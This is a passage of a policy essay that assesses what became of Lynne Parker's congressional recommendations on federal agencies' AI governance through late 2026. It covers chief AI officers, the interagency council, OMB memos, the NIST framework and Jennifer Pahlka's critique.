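OMB's guidance was already almost a year late when Parker gave her hopeful interview to Federal News Network in August 2022, so later events can't fully explain why she sounded much gloomier in the Senate. But her complaint about the vacancy in her old job was new, because it could only arise after she left.

Parker may have criticized OMB and the White House more freely because she had left, but the change of subject, from research to agencies' own use of AI, probably mattered more. NSF could fund an institute without waiting for OMB's memorandum, so research could go well while rules for agencies' own AI made no progress. Her written testimony fits this interpretation, since she criticized none of the research programs she had praised in 2022 and asked Congress to fund NAIRR.

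## What did Parker tell Congress to change, and what came of it?

Parker ended her written testimony with ten recommendations. She addressed seven to Congress, one each to OMB and OPM, and one to a council that did not yet exist. By late 2026 the executive branch had done much of what she wanted on officers, guidance and planning, but mostly through orders and memos rather than the laws she had asked for.

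| | What Parker asked for | Of whom | Where it stood by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make agencies use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for all their AI | Congress | Apparently not a requirement; OMB has its own list of safeguards for high-impact AI |
| 2 | Finish the guidance on agencies' use of AI | OMB | Done in March 2024; OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
| 3 | Make every agency, department and bureau publish an AI strategy and keep it current | Congress | Partly done; OMB told large agencies to publish one by September 2025 |
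| 4 | Make each agency hire and resource a chief AI officer | Congress | Done by executive order and OMB memo; many officers are acting or hard to identify |
| 5 | Create a Chief AI Officers Council, led jointly by OMB and the NAIIO | Congress | The council exists under an OMB memo, with OMB alone in the chair |
| 6 | Search the AI use case inventories for common needs and pick dozens of processes AI could transform | The new council | Partly done; the council's job includes promoting shared tools and good examples |
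| 7 | Put AI innovation funds in agencies' annual budgets | Congress | Unclear; OMB told agencies to allocate resources themselves |
| 8 | Finish the AI occupational series | OPM | Unclear; OPM moved to speed up hiring for some AI jobs |
| 9 | Describe AI jobs and the skills they need in a national framework, like the existing one for cybersecurity | Congress | Unclear |
| 10 | Authorize and fund NAIRR | Congress | A pilot is running; the bill had not passed by September 2026 |

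It is hard to tell what happened to the innovation funds, the occupational series and the skills framework. None of them appears in GAO's summary of AI requirements as of July 2025, but that summary is short and covers only duties with work still due, so their absence is weak evidence.

### Chief AI officers

Parker wanted one official in each agency to oversee its AI strategy and coordinate how it designs, buys, uses and manages AI. That official would also represent the agency in government discussions of responsible use and keep in touch with its representative on the interagency research committee. Without this official, an agency's researchers, lawyers and purchasing staff could each make decisions about AI with no one aware of all of them.

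Parker would have let an agency give the job to its chief information officer, chief data officer or chief technology officer as a second post instead of appointing someone new. She wrote that AI required different expertise from running IT or data in general, but she wanted agencies to choose the arrangement that suited them. A small agency may not have enough AI work to occupy a senior official. The risk is that someone who already runs an IT department will give AI only the time left over.

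The idea of a chief AI officer was not entirely Parker's. Executive Order 13960 already required agencies to name a "responsible AI official," and she proposed that the chief AI officer fill that role. Axios reported that the Department of Health and Human Services was on its second chief AI officer since 2021. There is no good evidence that her testimony caused what happened next.

President Biden set a government-wide AI policy on October 30, 2023, in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order was the first to require agencies to appoint chief AI officers, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. OMB released its draft guidance two days later, somewhat after the summer date that had encouraged Parker. It published the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and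 Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on March 28, 2024, about two and a half years after the legal deadline, and gave agencies 60 days to appoint their officers.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the officers survived. OMB's memo stayed in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and the new memo again gave agencies 60 days to keep or name an officer. Under it, the officers must:

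- advise the head of the agency on AI, and on spending for it;
- promote AI and check that the agency's use of it follows the law and OMB's rules;
- maintain the AI use case inventory;
- set up ways to identify, test and monitor high-impact AI;
- represent the agency on AI councils and similar bodies.

This is close to Parker's job description, with more detail about risk. OMB also agreed with her that the officer could hold another post, provided that the person has "significant expertise in AI." In large agencies, the officer must be a senior executive or equivalent and serves as vice-chair of an AI board led by the deputy secretary. A junior official would struggle to make another division change its plans, a problem that these requirements address and Parker's proposal left to the agencies.

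### The council

Parker's council was meant to be the central body she said the government lacked. She wanted OMB and the NAIIO to lead it together, OMB because of its role in managing agencies and the NAIIO because OSTP knew more about AI, already had a network across the agencies and could bring in outside experts. The General Services Administration would contribute lessons from its work helping agencies adopt AI.

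This division of labor is sensible, though joint leadership has a cost. If OMB and OSTP disagree, a council with two leaders can stall.

A coordinating body also already existed on paper. GAO lists a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2016, whose duties include coordinating the use of AI "in the operation of the federal government." Parker's testimony doesn't mention the subcommittee, which might have been inactive in this area or too weak to matter. Either way, its existence suggests that assigning the task to a group of officials was not enough.

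Biden's order made OMB's director the chair of the new council and OSTP's director the vice-chair, which came fairly close to what Parker had proposed. Under the 2025 memo, which moved further from her proposal, OMB convenes and chairs the council alone, and OSTP is an ordinary member alongside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the chief AI officers of large agencies. OMB gave the NAIIO no role of its own in the council.

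OMB was supposed to convene the new council by early July 2025. Later that month, the White House's AI Action Plan called the council the "primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption," but MeriTalk could find no current information about its members or what it did. The CAIO Council's public page, *Leadership & Members*, now lists 21 member agencies and names Gregory Barbaccia, who was also the federal chief information officer, as the council's leader. He was due to leave the CIO post at the end of August 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*).

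Parker had wanted Congress to create both the officers and the council. OMB created them by memo instead, so a later OMB director can change either without a vote in Congress. The council will also expire in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it. The inventories are harder to undo because Congress required them in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The strategies are more limited than Parker wanted. She hoped every agency would have one that covered both research and daily operations, and would update it regularly, perhaps every three years. OMB required them only from the large agencies and focused them on removing barriers to using AI.

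### Must agencies use the NIST framework?

Parker wanted the NIST framework to be only a first step, with further safeguards where the risks were more than insignificant. GAO's summary of agencies' duties lists NIST's duty to develop and update the framework and a general duty to follow AI standards, but it doesn't mention using the framework.

OMB requires its own minimum practices only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. This keeps Parker's idea that safeguards should depend on risk, but drops the common assessment she wanted every project to start with. Dropping it could save an agency with hundreds of harmless uses a lot of paperwork. But an agency could also avoid the high-impact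 rules by deciding that an AI score is only one factor in a benefits decision.

Chief AI officers can also waive a safeguard if they find in writing that following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. They must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries. They can also approve small pilots without the full safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memo describes these officials as "change agents and AI advocates." Asking an advocate for AI to decide when its safeguards can be dropped is uncomfortable, although OMB requires a process for independent review before an agency accepts the risks of a high-impact use.

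Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have disagreed about how much changed between the two memos. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes their guidance as similar. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, found "starkly different approaches." They argue that Biden's team treated oversight as the way to adopt AI well, while Trump's team wants oversight to interfere as little as possible. Both readings can be right, because the officers, inventories and council remained but their purpose changed.

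Denford and colleagues also compared the backgrounds of 17 members of Biden's council and nine of Trump's. They found that 89 percent of Trump's members had come from another government job, against 19 percent of Biden's, and that more of Trump's had worked in security and operations. But the 89 percent is only eight people, and one of the nine, Jonathan Mayer, had left his post as chief AI officer at the Justice Department in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media. The memos are better evidence of the change in approach.

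### Who has held the job?

GovCIO Media's list, updated on October 19, 2026, suggests that requiring a post is easier than keeping it filled. Of the 25 departments and agencies listed, six had an officer marked "unknown," including Homeland Security, Justice and Energy. Another seven had an acting officer, though two of those entries were uncertain. The list relies partly on LinkedIn profiles and agencies' websites, so "unknown" doesn't necessarily mean vacant. But outsiders can't easily hold the person responsible for an agency's AI to account if they can't find out who it is.

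About ten of the officials on the list combined the AI role with another senior post, usually in IT or data, so Parker's exception has become common. Several now have the title chief "super intelligence" officer because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence."

For *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026), Brookings studied 27 former chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom sent them in a new direction. This makes sense if agencies often give the title to someone who already runs IT or data. The result counts slightly against Parker's claim that the job needs different expertise, though people can learn a lot in a post and still return to their old field. The study covers only careers, so it doesn't show whether agencies with better officers used AI better.

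### Pahlka's objection

Eight months after Parker's hearing, Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy US chief technology officer, gave the same Senate committee a different diagnosis. In *Testimony of Jennifer Pahlka* (2024), she argued that whether agencies had enough competent people, and whether those people were free to do their jobs, mattered more than strict rules or enthusiastic adoption, either of which could still lead to bad results. She added that Congress could help by removing rules as well as adding them.

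Pahlka described a team that could not release software for new GPS satellites because one component broke it. Officials wrongly believed that Congress required the component. Congress had told OMB in 1996 to issue general guidance on making software systems work together, and the component had served as an example of how to do it. Cautious officials lower down turned the example into a recommendation and then into a requirement. The project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

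That is a serious warning for several of Parker's proposals. If Congress makes every agency use the NIST framework, a nervous manager might demand a long risk report for software that reads handwriting on envelopes. Pahlka warned that even a law telling agencies to write plans can make those agencies more rigid, and this applies to Parker's AI strategies. Pahlka's objection is weaker where AI can deny someone benefits, because skilled and well-meaning staff may still miss an error that a required test would catch. She accepted that some safeguards were necessary and thought Biden's order struck a reasonable balance.

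There is already some evidence that agencies are being given more mandates than they can meet. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB, on carrying out federal AI requirements. By July 2025, only three of the agencies had completed any, for a total of four recommendations. The change of president and of rules in between may explain some of this, but the rate is poor given that most of the work was already required.

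Parker did ask for resources as well as mandates. The innovation funds she proposed come closest to meeting Pahlka's objection because they would be part of agencies' annual budgets. Pahlka wanted steady funding for a permanent team that keeps improving its software. Agencies now tend to get a large sum for a project, hire a contractor and lose most of the knowledge when the contract ends. An annual fund could support such a team, as long as agencies don't spend it all on short contracts.

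Money for AI has grown enormously, but too unevenly to give civilian agencies the broad support Parker had in mind. Denford and colleagues report that the government's committed spending on AI contracts rose from $355 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. That is roughly a twentyfold increase, though they give it as 966 percent, which doesn't match the dollar figures. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had AI contracts. The Defense Department's could be worth up to $90 billion, while the Interior Department's came to $1.5 million.

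Her hiring proposals only partly address Pahlka's concerns. An occupational series would help agencies describe AI jobs, but Pahlka's complaint was about what happens after agencies advertise them. For about 90 percent of openly advertised federal jobs, agencies relied on a résumé check by a general human resources officer and on applicants' ratings of their own skills. Half of all hiring attempts failed, often because managers received a list with no qualified candidates. OPM was about to let agencies hire directly for several AI-related jobs, but each agency would still have to run a separate process for each opening. Pahlka wanted agencies to share pools of candidates whom experts had tested.

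Parker was more optimistic than many about pay because most agencies need people who can use and manage AI that others have built, and they are much cheaper to hire than the researchers who train new models. Many of these people were willing to join the government but got stuck in hiring processes that could last nine months. Since then, thousands of technologists have left the government, according to Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*. A new occupational series won't help an agency much if it loses experienced staff faster than it can replace them.

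### Parker's return to OSTP

Parker was back at OSTP when OMB issued its new memo in April 2025. In a statement published by the White House (2025), she called that memo and another on buying AI "much needed guidance" that would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions," save agencies money and support competition. Two years earlier she had complained that agencies had too little guidance. Her new emphasis on removing restrictions may reflect her own view of the 2024 memo, but she was also speaking for an administration that had ordered that memo replaced.

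OMB revised the memos in coordination with OSTP, so Parker was at least well placed to apply her own advice. The revised memos match much of it, including chief AI officers, public strategies and safeguards that depend on risk. The AI Action Plan, released while she was still at OSTP, also gave the council something like the central role she had wanted for it. But this doesn't show how much she did personally, and the administration did not adopt her plan for joint leadership. She may have lost that argument, changed her mind or never raised it.

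### Does 2026 support the case for a standing coordinator?

Parker argued for coordination in 2023. Events in 2026 are a useful test of her argument, but she did not make the comparison that follows.

Parker's old office still exists in law, but it is unclear how much coordinating it does. GovCIO Media's list of AI leaders omits the office and names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the White House lead on AI. Trump chose Clayton in early October 2026 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Clayton replaced David Sacks, a part-time adviser who had left in March when he reached a 130-day limit. The White House had gone about six months without a designated lead on AI, a gap similar to the one Parker had complained about.

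Clayton's group has authority that the NAIIO never had, since its members report directly to the president and the chief of staff. But the group is temporary. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), so its deadline is about the beginning of February 2027. Clayton also has to run the intelligence agencies. If the group ends then, someone else will have to make sure that agencies carry out its recommendations.

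The group must also reconcile officials who disagree about policy. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight of powerful AI models, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are more worried that rules would slow development or reduce competition. The NAIIO couldn't have settled that disagreement, so in this respect the events of 2026 favor a coordinator close to the president over an office like Parker's.

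The case for a permanent office is stronger for routine work. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, argues in *AI in the Federal Government* that agencies still adopt AI separately despite presidential orders from both parties, which limits what the government can do with it. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, told Curi that the task force might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Someone would then have more coordination to do after the task force has finished. Kupor also runs OPM, so he is in a position to address the hiring problems that Parker and Pahlka described.

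The Commerce Department already runs voluntary reviews of leading AI models, and Curi reports that it has reviewed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation need technical staff who can report unwelcome findings, which is hard if their jobs or budgets depend on political favor. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants Congress to authorize the center, increase its funding and protect its mission from "political turnover" (*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). Parker's old office was authorized by law but still went at least nine months without a director. Authorization would make the center harder to abolish, but its evaluators would also need secure funding and leaders willing to publish results that the White House or a company dislikes.
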